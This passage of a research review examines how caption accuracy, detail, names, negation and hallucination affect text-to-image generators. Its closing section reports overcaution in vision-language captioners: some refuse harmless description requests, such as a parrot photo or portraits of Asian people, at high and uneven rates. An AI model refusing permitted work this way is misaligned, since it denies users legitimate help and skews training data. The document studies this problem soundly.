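The captions are also often wrong. When people checked one sentence from each of about 2,800 captions, they judged 66.6% of the sentences correct. When LLaVA checked claims from its own captions, it accepted a higher share, marking 83.6% of the spatial claims as correct.

For the main experiment, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 13,500 images, each with a general caption and a spatial one, using one of the two at random each time. They also varied the share of spatial captions and, in separate runs, chose images by the number of objects in them. The table gives the spatial score from T2I-CompBench, where higher is better.

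| Further training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Number of images | Spatial score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.151 |
| 25% spatial captions | 13,500 | 0.154 |
| 50% spatial captions | 13,500 | 0.178 |
| 75% spatial captions | 13,500 | 0.161 |
| 100% spatial captions | 13,500 | 0.140 |
| Images with fewer than 6 objects | 444 | 0.131 |
| Images with more than 18 objects | 444 | 0.213 |

The paper reports a 22% improvement over the original Stable Diffusion, from 0.151 to 0.184, but the extra training and the choice of images could also have helped. The runs with different shares of spatial captions are a better test of the captions because nothing else changed. Going from 25% to 50% spatial captions raised the score by 0.024, to 0.178. That gain is probably more than chance, although the main run also used 50% and scored 0.184. There was no run without any spatial captions.

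A generator trained only on spatial captions often failed to draw the objects in the prompt and scored below the original model, so adding more of these captions did not always help. The choice of images mattered even more. Training on crowded scenes gave the best score, while training on sparse ones made the generator worse than before. Even a good captioner has few spatial relations to describe in a photograph of one cat on a plain background.

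Results on VISOR, a benchmark of prompts with two objects and a relation between them, suggest that much of the improvement came from drawing both objects more often. Before the training, 47.8% of images contained both objects, and 63.2% of those had them in the right arrangement, so 30.3% of all images were correct. After the main experiment, the three figures were 53.6%, 67.2% and 36.0%. If the generator had only become better at drawing both objects, the overall rate would have reached 33.9%, which accounts for over half of the gain. Two objects placed at random will also satisfy "left of" about half the time, so the arrangement figure is less impressive than it looks.

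The text encoder is also part of the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings for about 37,000 pairs of prompts such as "an airplane above an apple" and "an apple above an airplane". The average cosine similarity was at least 0.92 for every relation they tested, so the generator received nearly the same input for opposite requests. After they trained the encoder on spatial captions, the similarity fell to between 0.84 and 0.87. When they left the encoder unchanged and trained only the rest of the generator, the spatial score rose to 0.161, a gain about a third as large as the one from training both.

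RECAP independently supports this. Its long captions improved the position score over the alt-text control, even though nobody had asked the captioner to focus on position. Together, the two projects are good evidence that captions with more spatial information improve a generator's handling of space. They don't show how much of DALL-E 3's difficulty came from its captioner.

However, general dense captions may not be enough to teach a generator spatial relations. PixArt-α was trained on LLaVA's dense captions but scored only 0.08 on GenEval's position prompts, compared with 0.07 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained on 444 crowded images scored 0.11. Stable Diffusion XL scored highest, at 0.15, without SPRIGHT, so the generator's size and design must matter too.

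### Names and knowledge

The person who puts a photograph on a web page often knows things the image doesn't show. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture whose web caption describes a male northern cardinal feeding a fledgling. The synthetic caption mentions only two birds on a tree branch, omitting the name, as happened with the Kawasaki jet ski.

Some captioners leave out names because their training captions did. Conceptual Captions, a popular dataset, replaced names with general terms, which makes captioning easier to learn. A web caption about Justin Timberlake performing at a 2017 festival in Franklin, Tennessee, became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". BLIP, the captioner behind LAION COCO, was trained partly on this dataset, which made it less likely to name people. Newer VLMs can supply many more names, although some refuse to identify people.

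To restore the names, Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT merge the web caption and the synthetic caption for each of a million images. They used the results to train a cheaper language model, LLaMA-2, which merged captions for another 120 million. They then trained VLMs on web, synthetic or merged captions for the same images. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, the VLMs scored 48.7% with web captions, 43.2% with synthetic ones and 49.8% with merged ones. The largest loss from synthetic captions was in reading text, where accuracy fell from 34.1% to 12.9%. Merging raised it only to 20.0%.

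The evidence about names consists of examples, not a score. VLMs trained on web or merged captions could identify celebrities, book authors and event locations, while the VLM trained on synthetic captions gave only general descriptions. All these results concern models that write text about images. An image generator learns from the same pairs in the opposite direction, so it should also perform worse when names are missing, but *CapsFusion* does not test a generator.

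The language model that merges the web and synthetic captions can't see the image, so it can't check the merged caption against it. In one example from the paper, the web caption announces a comic trailer for the game Minecraft, and the synthetic caption describes a man holding a creeper, one of the game's monsters. The merged caption includes the claim that the trailer "has been released", which an image can't show.

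*Altogether* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving the captioner both the image and its alt-text. Annotators edited the alt-text over two rounds, keeping specific terms, removing anything the image did not show and adding what was missing. They turned "Common iguana, 06/01/2004" into a description of an iguana with a grey head and a green body climbing on a branch. An annotator working from the picture alone might have written "lizard". The captioner learned from about 23,000 images annotated this way.

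This captioner's training objective is close to the one for OpenAI's captioner, except that it also conditions on the alt-text. If the alt-text contains "iguana" and the image embedding is consistent with one, the captioner can give the word a high probability even if it could not have recognised the animal from the image alone. The training software sometimes left the alt-text blank so that the captioner could also handle images without any.

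Xu and colleagues tested the captioner on 500 images from Wikipedia. They compared the noun phrases in each caption with those in a human-edited reference, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and extra phrases. The captioner scored 25.2 with the alt-text and 19.2 without it, while GPT-4o, which did not get the alt-text, scored 5.0. The 6-point difference between the captioner's two scores is a better measure of what alt-text contributes than its lead over GPT-4o. Most of that lead remained without alt-text, probably because the references came from the same editing process as the captioner's training examples.

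Unlike Yu and colleagues, they also trained generators. They report that synthetic captions made the generated images considerably more similar to the prompts, and that generators did best with 100% synthetic captions. For training CLIP, an image-text encoder, the best share was only 15%. The result for generators need not conflict with the equal mix of original and synthetic captions in Stable Diffusion 3, whose captioner did not work from the alt-text. There is less reason to keep the original captions if the synthetic ones already contain the names. But as with OpenAI's CLIP scores, losing rare names would hardly change average similarity.

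Other developers have adopted similar methods. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), which captions a billion images, gives the captioner each image's page title and alt-text, with an instruction to use any brand name found there. *Z-Image* puts information from its metadata into all five of its caption types, including the tags and simulated prompts. *Lens* relies more on the captioner's own knowledge. It instructs the captioner to name well-known landmarks, celebrities, characters and dishes instead of giving a "common description", but this won't help the captioner identify an obscure jet ski.

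The billion-image instruction also tells the captioner to leave out anything it can't tell with certainty from the image. A cautious captioner will write "a bird" for many species it could have named correctly, but a less cautious one will invent some species names, as DALL-E 3's did. Alt-text eases this trade-off by giving the captioner evidence for a name.

The *EvalGIM* experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of how losing names from captions affects generators. Leaving out the original captions was especially harmful on ImageNet prompts. ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds and bird species, which is where generic captions should hurt most. But those prompts are also very short, so their length may have caused the problem instead. A cleaner experiment would train generators on two sets of captions that differ only in whether they include the names, then prompt the generators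 with those names.

Until generators learn more names, users can describe what they want. *TextTIGER* (2025) observes that even advanced generators may confuse named entities or miss their distinctive features. It tests whether adding background information about them from Wikipedia to the prompt improves the image. This should work better for a building with an unusual roof than for a person's face, which is very hard to describe.

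### Absence, unusual states and counts

A captioner can't list everything that is absent from a photograph. People mention an absence when they expected something to be there, as in "a street with no cars", and even then it is a small part of what they write. Captioners may also be told not to mention absences. *Lens*, for example, bans "no visible text", which removes captions that could help a generator learn what "no text" means.

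Suppose that 10,000 training captions contain the word "lamp", and 20 of them describe a room without one. Then 99.8% of the images paired with the word show a lamp. A generator that fit every caption perfectly would still leave the lamp out in those 20 cases. But real generators recombine parts of captions. They learn a strong association between "lamp" and images of lamps, and have only a few examples from which to learn that "without" reverses it.

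Generators still have this problem. In November 2026, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, published a test of six of them. Each negated prompt, such as one for a desk without a lamp, has a positive partner that asks for the lamp. Where the software allowed it, both prompts started from the same random noise. Three vision models then estimated how clearly the lamp appeared in each image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers took the median. The score for a pair is:

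negation sensitivity = R⁺ − R⁻

R⁺ is the estimate for the positive prompt, and R⁻ is the estimate for the negated one. A generator that always followed the prompt would ideally score 1, and one that ignored negation would score 0. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored 0.038 or less on about 152,000 pairs. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09 on smaller samples, and they still scored higher when the researchers gave the open generators the same prompts.

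These scores probably make the generators look worse than they are. Even when the prompt asked for an object, the average estimate was only about 0.64, so a perfect score was out of reach. More concretely, the unwanted object was clearly present under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs, depending on the generator, and only partly suppressed in another 9% to 25%. Most of the other images were too unclear for the vision models to classify. Gautam and colleagues found almost no cases in which the object appeared only when the prompt excluded it. A study with nine human annotators supported both the high rate of unwanted objects and the lack of such reversals.

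Some of the benchmark's prompts also describe unusual states, using words such as "unlit" and "unopened". FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all drew open pitcher plants when prompted for an unopened one. The tested generators date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better.

Gautam and colleagues do not test whether training captions cause these failures, and the text encoder could again be the cause. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes a way to remove the negated concept from CLIP's text embedding before it reaches GALIP, an image generator that uses CLIP. On 107 negated prompts, this raised accuracy by up to 37% over the alternatives. *Know "No" Better* (2025) replaces the CLIP encoder in two versions of Stable Diffusion with one trained to understand negation. If a generator improves when only its encoder's output changes, its own training captions can't be the only cause.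 But CLIP learned from web captions, and a shortage of negation in them may have caused its weakness.

CLIP cannot explain every case, because FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image use language models as their text encoders. A language model should have no trouble telling a desk with a lamp from a desk without one. Both generators still mostly fail to act on the distinction, which makes a lack of training examples a more likely explanation.

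Chatterjee and colleagues added negation to the captions by replacing some of SPRIGHT's spatial phrases with negated equivalents, so that "to the right of a dog" might become "not to the left of a dog". On prompts that used only negated relations, the spatial score barely rose, from 0.066 to 0.069. This is weak evidence against the caption explanation, because learning which side "not to the left" refers to is a different task from learning to leave out a lamp. A better test would add many true statements of absence to the training captions, then give the generator prompts like those in Gautam and colleagues' benchmark.

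Captions, including alt-text, often leave out exact counts too. Even *Lens*, which asks for a caption good enough to reconstruct the image, makes the number of each object optional. If most captions for pictures of seven apples use "several apples" or "a bowl of apples", the image generator has few examples from which to learn what "seven" means.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better captions help with counting. RECAP's long captions led to fewer counting errors than the alt-text control, but the experiment does not show that numbers in the captions were the reason. In the SPRIGHT experiment, training on crowded images raised the GenEval counting score from 0.44 to 0.49. The captioning instruction had not asked for counts, so exposure to many objects may help by itself.

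Developers who want more counts in their captions will also have trouble checking those counts. In Oh and colleagues' audit, the two judges agreed on only 85.1% of claims about number, the lowest rate for any type of claim. These caption experiments used older versions of Stable Diffusion, and Gautam and colleagues' benchmark does not include counting, so neither shows how much caption gaps still affect counting in current systems.

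### Features that captions take for granted

Captions also tend to leave out what seems obvious, such as the colour of a yellow banana, and this gives generators defaults like the white kitchens in the earlier example. In *GRADE*, Rassin and colleagues measured how often generators have a strong default for such features. They tested 12 generators on 100 common concepts, with about four features for each, such as the shape of a cookie or whether an umbrella is open.

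For each concept, a language model wrote three ordinary prompts and three odd ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, without specifying the features. Each generator made 100 images per prompt, and GPT-4o recorded the features. Its answers matched the majority of three human annotators for 90% of a sample of 1,000 images. The researchers then calculated diversity from the share of images, p, with each value of a feature:

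diversity = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of possible values. For a feature with two values, an even split scores 1, a split of 80 to 20 scores 0.72, and a split of 98 to 2 scores 0.14. Rassin and colleagues say a feature has a default if one value appears at least 80% of the time. Depending on the generator, 39% to 56% of concept-feature combinations had a default. In one of their examples, 98% of the cookies were round.

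They traced these defaults to training data by comparing three versions of Stable Diffusion with LAION. For captions that left the feature out, its frequencies in the generated images were close to those in the training images. An exact match would have required changing the feature in 10% to 13% of the generated images, or in 17% or 18% with new prompts.

Rassin and colleagues conclude that captions that leave features out are a key reason for the low diversity. Their results show that when captions omit a feature, generators reproduce its most common value among the images with those captions. For bananas, that value may be yellow because most bananas in the whole collection are yellow, or because people mention the colour mainly when it is not yellow. Separating the two explanations would require counting the colours of all the bananas in LAION, including those whose captions mention colour,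 much as Seshadri and colleagues did for gender and occupation.

The comparison also covers only alt-text, and Rassin and colleagues did not train a generator on fuller captions to see whether its defaults changed. Dense synthetic captions would probably include the colour of most bananas, which should make the colour easier to control. The generator would then have fewer captions that omit the colour, from which it learns what to draw when the user doesn't specify one. Those captions might come from unusual pictures, such as black-and-white photographs or scenes where the banana is too small to describe.

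## Hallucinated details in training captions

The captioner that OpenAI built for DALL-E 3 often invented a genus and species when Betker and colleagues gave it a botanical drawing of a flower, even if the name was printed on the drawing. With pictures of birds, it either invented a species or didn't mention one. DALL-E 3 was unreliable on the same kinds of terms. One of the failures in their paper came from the prompt "Arum dioscoridis", the scientific name of a flowering plant.

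OpenAI's researchers blame the captioner and expect a better one to help, but they don't report testing this. Even with accurate captions, a generator would struggle with a rare plant if it had only a few pictures to learn from. But an invented name does more damage than a missing one because it ties the name to pictures of other species, as in the earlier example of the two birds.

One of the paper's sample photographs shows rhubarb in a jar. Its short caption describes "a jar of rhubarb liqueur", while its dense caption describes rhubarb "waiting to be pickled", so at least one of them is wrong.

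### Why captioners invent things

A captioner picks each word from the image and the words it has already written, and sometimes the earlier words alone make a particular next word likely. After "a man standing on a beach with a", "surfboard" is a likely next word even if the photograph doesn't contain one. Researchers call this knowledge of which words go together a language prior.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied the problem in captioners that predate VLMs. They introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which researchers still use. It comes in two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

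CHAIRᵢ = (mentioned objects that are not in the image) / (all mentioned objects)

CHAIRₛ = (captions that mention an absent object) / (all captions)

One captioner described a photograph without a bench as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". That caption mentions three objects, one of them absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 33%. It also counts as one bad caption towards CHAIRₛ. The measure covers only the 80 kinds of everyday object that annotators labelled in COCO and ignores colours, positions and species, so it would not have caught OpenAI's invented plants.

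Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, depending on the captioner. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the hallucinated objects, and all but one of the captioners hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object. The word "table" often followed "sitting" or "top", as in "a pile of luggage sitting on top of a table".

To test whether language priors caused the hallucinations, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict the next word from only the earlier words, and another to predict objects from only the image. One captioner had described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. "Fork" was the language model's top prediction but was not among the image model's leading predictions. In general, the captioners that hallucinated most made the mistakes a language model would make. The better captioners' mistakes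 were closer to the image model's, which suggests that they came from errors in recognizing what was in the image, not from ignoring it.

One hallucinated object can also lead to another. When the researchers blocked a captioner from naming absent objects, the rest of the sentence changed in 47.3% of the cases where it would otherwise have hallucinated. For example, a hallucinated cat might lead to a hallucinated chair, or a dog to a frisbee. Those captions averaged about nine words, so a dense caption of 100 words has far more room for one error to lead to others.

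Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, consider the main cause of hallucinated objects to be that certain objects regularly appear together in the training images. If so, adding more photographs with the same pairings won't help. They tried to break the pattern by swapping objects in the training captions, so that "a person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog". The captioner also received a list of the objects in each image, and they made the same swap there.

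For one captioner, the list of objects alone cut the share of captions mentioning an absent object from 10.1% to 6.4%. Adding the swaps lowered it only slightly further, to 5.9%. Giving the captioner better evidence about the image therefore helped much more than changing which objects it had learned to expect together.

VLMs still make this kind of mistake. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* includes a LLaVA caption that describes the four envelopes in a box of gelatine as "likely for mailing purposes". Lee and colleagues also trace most hallucinations to a mismatch between image features and language priors, and distinguish invented objects from real objects described with the wrong attributes.

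### How a false word changes the pictures

An average hallucination rate can hide a serious problem with a particular word. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of beaches, 100 of them with a surfboard. The captioner mentions a surfboard for 95 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Of the 185 images captioned "surfboard", 90 have no surfboard, so a generator that learned perfectly from these captions would leave the surfboard out of nearly half its pictures of "a surfboard on a beach". But if every caption also names five other objects correctly, CHAIRᵢ is only 1.7%.

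Language priors lead captioning models to add the same few objects to the same kinds of scene, so the errors are concentrated in a few words. Developers who check a random sample of captions may find an acceptable average error rate and miss the words that are wrong half the time.

### Accuracy against detail

Longer model-written captions usually contain more true details and more false ones. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) tested whether it matters more to a generator that captions include more true details or fewer false ones. They started with 8,012 images for which people had described both the whole scene and individual regions. The language model LLaMA-2 shortened each description to at most 77 tokens and also produced corrupted versions by editing the content, changing the structure or shuffling the words.

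The researchers controlled accuracy by changing the share of uncorrupted sentences, and detail by adding up to three descriptions of image regions. They chose PixArt-α because its text encoder can handle the longest captions, and trained it further on each set. The table gives the average score on five parts of T2I-CompBench, where higher is better.

| Uncorrupted sentences | No added descriptions | One | Two | Three |
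|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2377 | 0.2701 | 0.2814 | 0.3000 |
| 25% | 0.2565 | 0.2834 | 0.2927 | 0.3138 |
| 50% | 0.2826 | 0.3137 | 0.3167 | 0.3237 |
| 75% | 0.2987 | 0.3251 | 0.3281 | 0.3361 |
| 100% | 0.3196 | 0.3379 | 0.3408 | 0.3471 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than detail. Fully accurate captions without added descriptions scored 0.3196, while corrupted captions with three added descriptions scored 0.3000, even though they were nearly three times as long. Detail also helped less as accuracy rose. Adding three descriptions raised the score by 0.062 when every sentence was corrupted, but by only 0.028 when none was.

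That conclusion depends on comparing the extremes. With half the sentences corrupted, captions with three added descriptions scored 0.3237, higher than fully accurate captions with none. Starting from 75% accuracy, adding one description raised the score by 0.026, while correcting all the remaining errors raised it by 0.021. For spatial relations, fully corrupted captions with three added descriptions scored 0.173, compared with 0.151 for fully accurate captions with none.

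Cheng and colleagues note that most of a corrupted sentence is usually still true, so the 0% row overstates how bad the captions were. Shuffled words are also unlike a VLM's mistakes, which are written in fluent English. The safest reading is that accuracy and detail both help, and that a developer should not give up a lot of detail to remove the last few errors.

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues used real captioners (LLaVA, BLIP-2 and uform, a small open model) to write concise captions for 118,000 COCO images. They then trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on each model's captions, and used LLaVA-1.5 to judge the captions' accuracy.

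| Captioner | Objects per caption | Accuracy of statements | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.90 | 91.1% | 0.3838 | 0.3652 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.12 | 93.1% | 0.3770 | 0.3379 |
| uform | 6.52 | 83.1% | 0.3710 | 0.3277 |

Captions from uform named about three times as many objects as BLIP-2's but produced slightly worse generators. This result supports the case for accuracy more directly than the first experiment does, because the errors came from real captioners. LLaVA's captions produced the best generators, though they were neither the most accurate nor the most detailed. However, with only three captioners, other differences between them could explain the results, and the gap between BLIP-2 and uform is at most 0.01. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a LLaVA judge may favour LLaVA's captions.

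### Training on captions with known hallucination rates

*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, a December 2024 draft by researchers at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University, studies longer captions. The hallucination rates given earlier (17% to 20% of objects in the synthetic captions and about 19% in the original text) come from GPT-4o, which listed the objects in each caption and checked three times whether each one was in the image. The synthetic captions mention about 6.5 objects each, so they average at least one false object each.

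The researchers first tested whether the effect of these caption differences disappears with further training. They trained copies of the same generator on the same images with different captions, using the same random seed, and measured how far apart the copies' predictions were. The gap grew, then levelled off and did not close. The choice of captions therefore has a lasting effect, but this does not show that hallucinations cause it. Two sets of equally accurate captions with different wording might produce a similar gap, and the draft does not test this.

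The researchers then tried to reduce the influence of possibly hallucinated words on the generator. They had a VLM estimate the probability of each word in a caption from the preceding words, without the image. A word that is easy to predict this way, like "mailing" after "envelopes", may come more from a language prior than from the picture. They reduced the weight of such words in the layers through which text influences the image.

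The test used 200 prompts about each of four topics, and GPT-4o judged whether the images matched the prompts. All the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained on the same 400,000 images.

| Training captions | FID (lower is better) | Position | Colour | Number | Other features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 26.38 | 27% | 43% | 19% | 57% | 36.5% |
| Share-Captioner | 27.13 | 31% | 53% | 21% | 61% | 41.5% |
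| Share-Captioner, reweighted | 24.63 | 33% | 55% | 20% | 64% | 43.0% |
| LLaVA | 27.25 | 30% | 44% | 21% | 60% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA, reweighted | 31.50 | 27% | 56% | 12% | 66% | 40.3% |

Reweighting had mixed results. With LLaVA's captions, it improved colour considerably, but FID worsened from 27.25 to 31.50 and accuracy on numbers fell from 21% to 12%. The average rose by 1.5 points for both captioners, or 12 prompts out of 800, which could easily be chance.

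Caption accuracy alone doesn't explain the rows without reweighting either. Share-Captioner hallucinated somewhat more than LLaVA, yet its captions produced the better generator. Its captions were also longer, but Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder would have cut off both models' captions at 77 tokens, so many of the hallucinations may never have reached the generator.

The draft is also unfinished, with "XXX" in place of the number of captions and "XX" in place of a third captioner's name. A table comparing settings of the method is labeled as using only LLaVA's captions, but its best row is identical to the Share-Captioner result. If the threshold works as the researchers describe, the best setting would reduce the weight of about 70% of the words, even though they say hallucinations make up only a small part of each caption. These problems don't affect the basic finding that captions from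 popular VLMs contained many false objects, but the results for the correction method need replication.

### Objects outside the crop

A caption that accurately describes a photograph can be wrong for the cropped version used in training. Cropping a photograph in the common 3:2 format to a square removes a third of its area, and cropping a 16:9 image removes 44%. If the captioner works from the full picture, its caption may mention a dog that the crop has partly or completely removed.

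Zeng and colleagues cite the developers of Stable Diffusion XL, who suggested that this mismatch may be one reason generators draw partial objects. To test the effect for i1, they trained one generator on ImageNet-22K with captions of the full images and another with captions of the cropped ones. The full-image captions scored 83.2 on DPG-Bench and 51.3 on PRISM-Bench, and the cropped-image captions scored 83.7 and 50.8. Zeng and colleagues credit cropping with better performance in their table heading but describe the results as similar in their text. The text is right, since each version scored higher on one benchmark and the differences are small.

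They crop before captioning anyway because it is faster. The test does not show whether the mismatch causes partial objects, since these benchmarks mostly measure whether an image contains what the prompt asks for, and a grader may accept half a dog as "a dog". The effect may also be larger for datasets with wider images or important objects near the edges.

### When errors help

Some errors in captions can improve a generator. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 generators with deliberate errors in their labels or captions. For ImageNet, they changed class labels at random. For CC3M, a set of captioned web images, they swapped captions between randomly chosen images. The share of corrupted labels or captions ranged from 0% to 20%.

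Generators trained with up to 7.5% of their labels or captions corrupted had better FID and produced more varied images than those trained on clean data. On CC3M, the CLIP score also improved, so the added variety did not come just from ignoring the prompts. With more corruption, almost all the measures eventually got worse, though some stayed better than with clean data.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each class of images forms a cluster and random noise perturbs the class label. A generator trained on a limited number of examples can stick too closely to them, and the noise discourages this. They prove that the noise increases the entropy H of the generated images, a measure of their variety:

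H(noisy labels) − H(clean labels) = Θ(γ²d)

Here γ is the noise strength, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and Θ means the difference grows in proportion to γ²d. They also prove that a small enough amount of noise brings the generated images closer to the true distribution.

These results do not mean that hallucinations are harmless, because a random swap is a very different error from an invented surfboard. If a share η of captions is swapped at random, the distribution of images for caption c becomes:

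p′(x|c) = (1 − η) p(x|c) + η p(x)

Most of the images with a given caption still match it, and the rest are a random sample of the whole collection. With η at 7.5%, for example, a few of the images captioned "surfboard" show kitchens and a few show cats.

A captioner's errors are different because they depend on the picture. If the captioner adds surfboards to empty beaches, the second term becomes the distribution of empty beaches instead of p(x). As in the bird example, guidance should remove most random errors but may preserve or even strengthen consistent ones.

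This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. Chen and colleagues also tried less uniform errors, limiting the wrong labels to certain ImageNet classes in one test and using GPT-4 to corrupt the captions in another. Small amounts of these errors still helped. But GPT-4 was altering text, so its errors could not depend on anything in the image that the caption left out. A better test would give the same false caption to every image of a certain kind, such as every empty beach, and compare the result with an equal number of random errors.

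Developers can probably get the benefit without any false captions. Chen and colleagues also trained generators on clean data while adding a little random noise to the embedding of each label or caption. This improved FID from 9.44 to 6.91 for one generator trained on ImageNet, and from 19.85 to 17.93 for one trained on CC3M.

### Captioners that hallucinate less

Hallucination rates vary widely between captioners. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, mentioned an absent object in 59.1% of its captions, and that 25.8% of all the objects it mentioned were absent. Changing the instruction reduced these figures to 45.1% and 20.9%. In Oh and colleagues' audit of Qwen3.5, only 2% to 3% of claims were unsupported. The studies used different images and ways of checking, so comparing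 them gives only a rough measure of progress, but newer captioners do seem much more accurate.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent compared caption datasets more directly in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They had GPT-4o split 1,000 captions from each dataset into separate visual details and check each one. They also ran their own captioner on the images from two older datasets.

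| Captions | Details per caption | False details | Captions with no false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion | 2.6 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Tencent's captioner, same images | 6.9 | 5.4% | 73.9% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Tencent's captioner, same images | 6.6 | 5.6% | 73.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M, Tencent's own dataset | 8.1 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

False details seem to cluster in the same captions. If each detail in Recap-DataComp-1B had an independent 24.9% chance of being false, only about 14% of captions would be free of errors, but 29.7% were. This may be because some images are harder to describe than others, and because one false detail can lead to another, as Rohrbach and colleagues found.

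To build their captioner, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 43,000 captions that GPT-4o had written with the help of alt-text and people had reviewed. The captioner then wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. Two larger models, one to split captions into details and the other to check them, picked the best and worst of each eight. The team used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that minimises this loss:

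loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the better caption and y₋ the worse one. π is the probability the captioner assigns to a caption, and π_ref is the probability from a fixed earlier version. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the captioner becomes more likely than the earlier version to write the better caption and less likely to write the worse one.

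Longer captions contain more mistakes on average, so a captioner trained this way could learn to write less instead of describing images more accurately. Zhang and colleagues therefore selected pairs so that the better and worse captions had similar lengths overall. When progress levelled off, they replaced the fixed version with the current one and generated new pairs. On a test set, the share of captions without a false detail rose from 48.3% for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 77.9%.

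It is less clear how much this helps an image generator. Zhang and colleagues trained Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT further on two million of the new captions and also replaced the test prompts with the new captions. They report that FID improved by 17.1 points on an internal test and 13.3 on COCO with both changes. On the internal test, changing only the prompts lowered FID from 62.4 to 49.1, and the extra training lowered it to 45.3. On COCO, training accounted for 5.6 of the 13.3 points. Even the gains from training may not come from the reduction in hallucinations, since the researchers did not train a second copy on less accurate captions of the same images.

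They did make a similar comparison for VLMs. A VLM trained on captions from the original Qwen2-VL-7B wrote captions without false details 65.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for one trained on the improved captions. Hallucinations in training captions can therefore carry over to a new VLM, which someone may then use to write more captions.

More recent work tries to reduce hallucinations without increasing omissions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) has a VLM caption an image, then has an image generator make new images from the caption. Objects that appear in both the original and the new images are probably real, and the researchers use this evidence to build preference pairs. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests captioners on 160 images with human-written descriptions and counts false claims and missing facts separately. A captioner that becomes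 more cautious will make fewer false claims but miss more facts, while one that gets better at interpreting images should improve on at least one count without getting worse on the other.

Rewarding completeness alone has the opposite risk. *CCCaption* (2026) found that CapRL, a captioner trained without a reward for correctness, hallucinated more than the Qwen model it started from, and its score fell by 1.3%. The paper's own captioner, trained with rewards for both completeness and correctness, scored 0.5% higher than its starting model. Those changes are small, but Rohrbach and colleagues found a larger one in 2018. When they trained a captioner to maximise CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, its CIDEr score rose, but the share of its captions that mentioned an object missing from the image also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

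## Refusals by safety-tuned captioners

Many of the VLMs that write training captions are also chat assistants, trained to decline requests that might cause harm. That training can also make them decline to describe a nude statue, a wound, a rifle or a street protest. A person in a chat can see the refusal and rephrase the question, but recaptioning software collects millions of answers that nobody reads, so what happens to a refusal depends on how the software is written.

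### How often captioners decline

Some VLMs from 2024 often refused harmless requests, and the refusal rate depended heavily on the model and even on how people accessed it. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 VLMs on 300 harmless questions about pictures, including a poster against domestic violence and a girl holding a parrot. Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of the questions on its website but only 31% through its developer interface. GPT-4V refused 2%. Among the open models, Qwen-VL-Chat refused most often, at 16%. The researchers chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models refuse ordinary captioning requests.

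Open VLMs rarely refuse a plain request for a description. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine of these models 200 images on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 protests and the detention camps in Xinjiang. When the prompt asked only for a description, 0.9% of the 10,800 responses were refusals. The researchers also asked about 52 of the subjects by name, without an image. The models refused 25.0% of these questions and 1.4% of the requests to describe the matching images.

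Questions about people can produce far more refusals. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six VLMs the same questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of those about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people.

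If Qwen2-VL refused caption requests at the same rates, removing the refused images from a set with equal numbers of Asian and Black portraits would leave it 43% Asian and 57% Black. But unlike a caption request, some of the questions invited judgements of character, such as what positive qualities the person had. Liao and colleagues also used only ten generated images per group. The gap persisted with ten real photographs per group, but a few unusual pictures could still have affected the exact rates.

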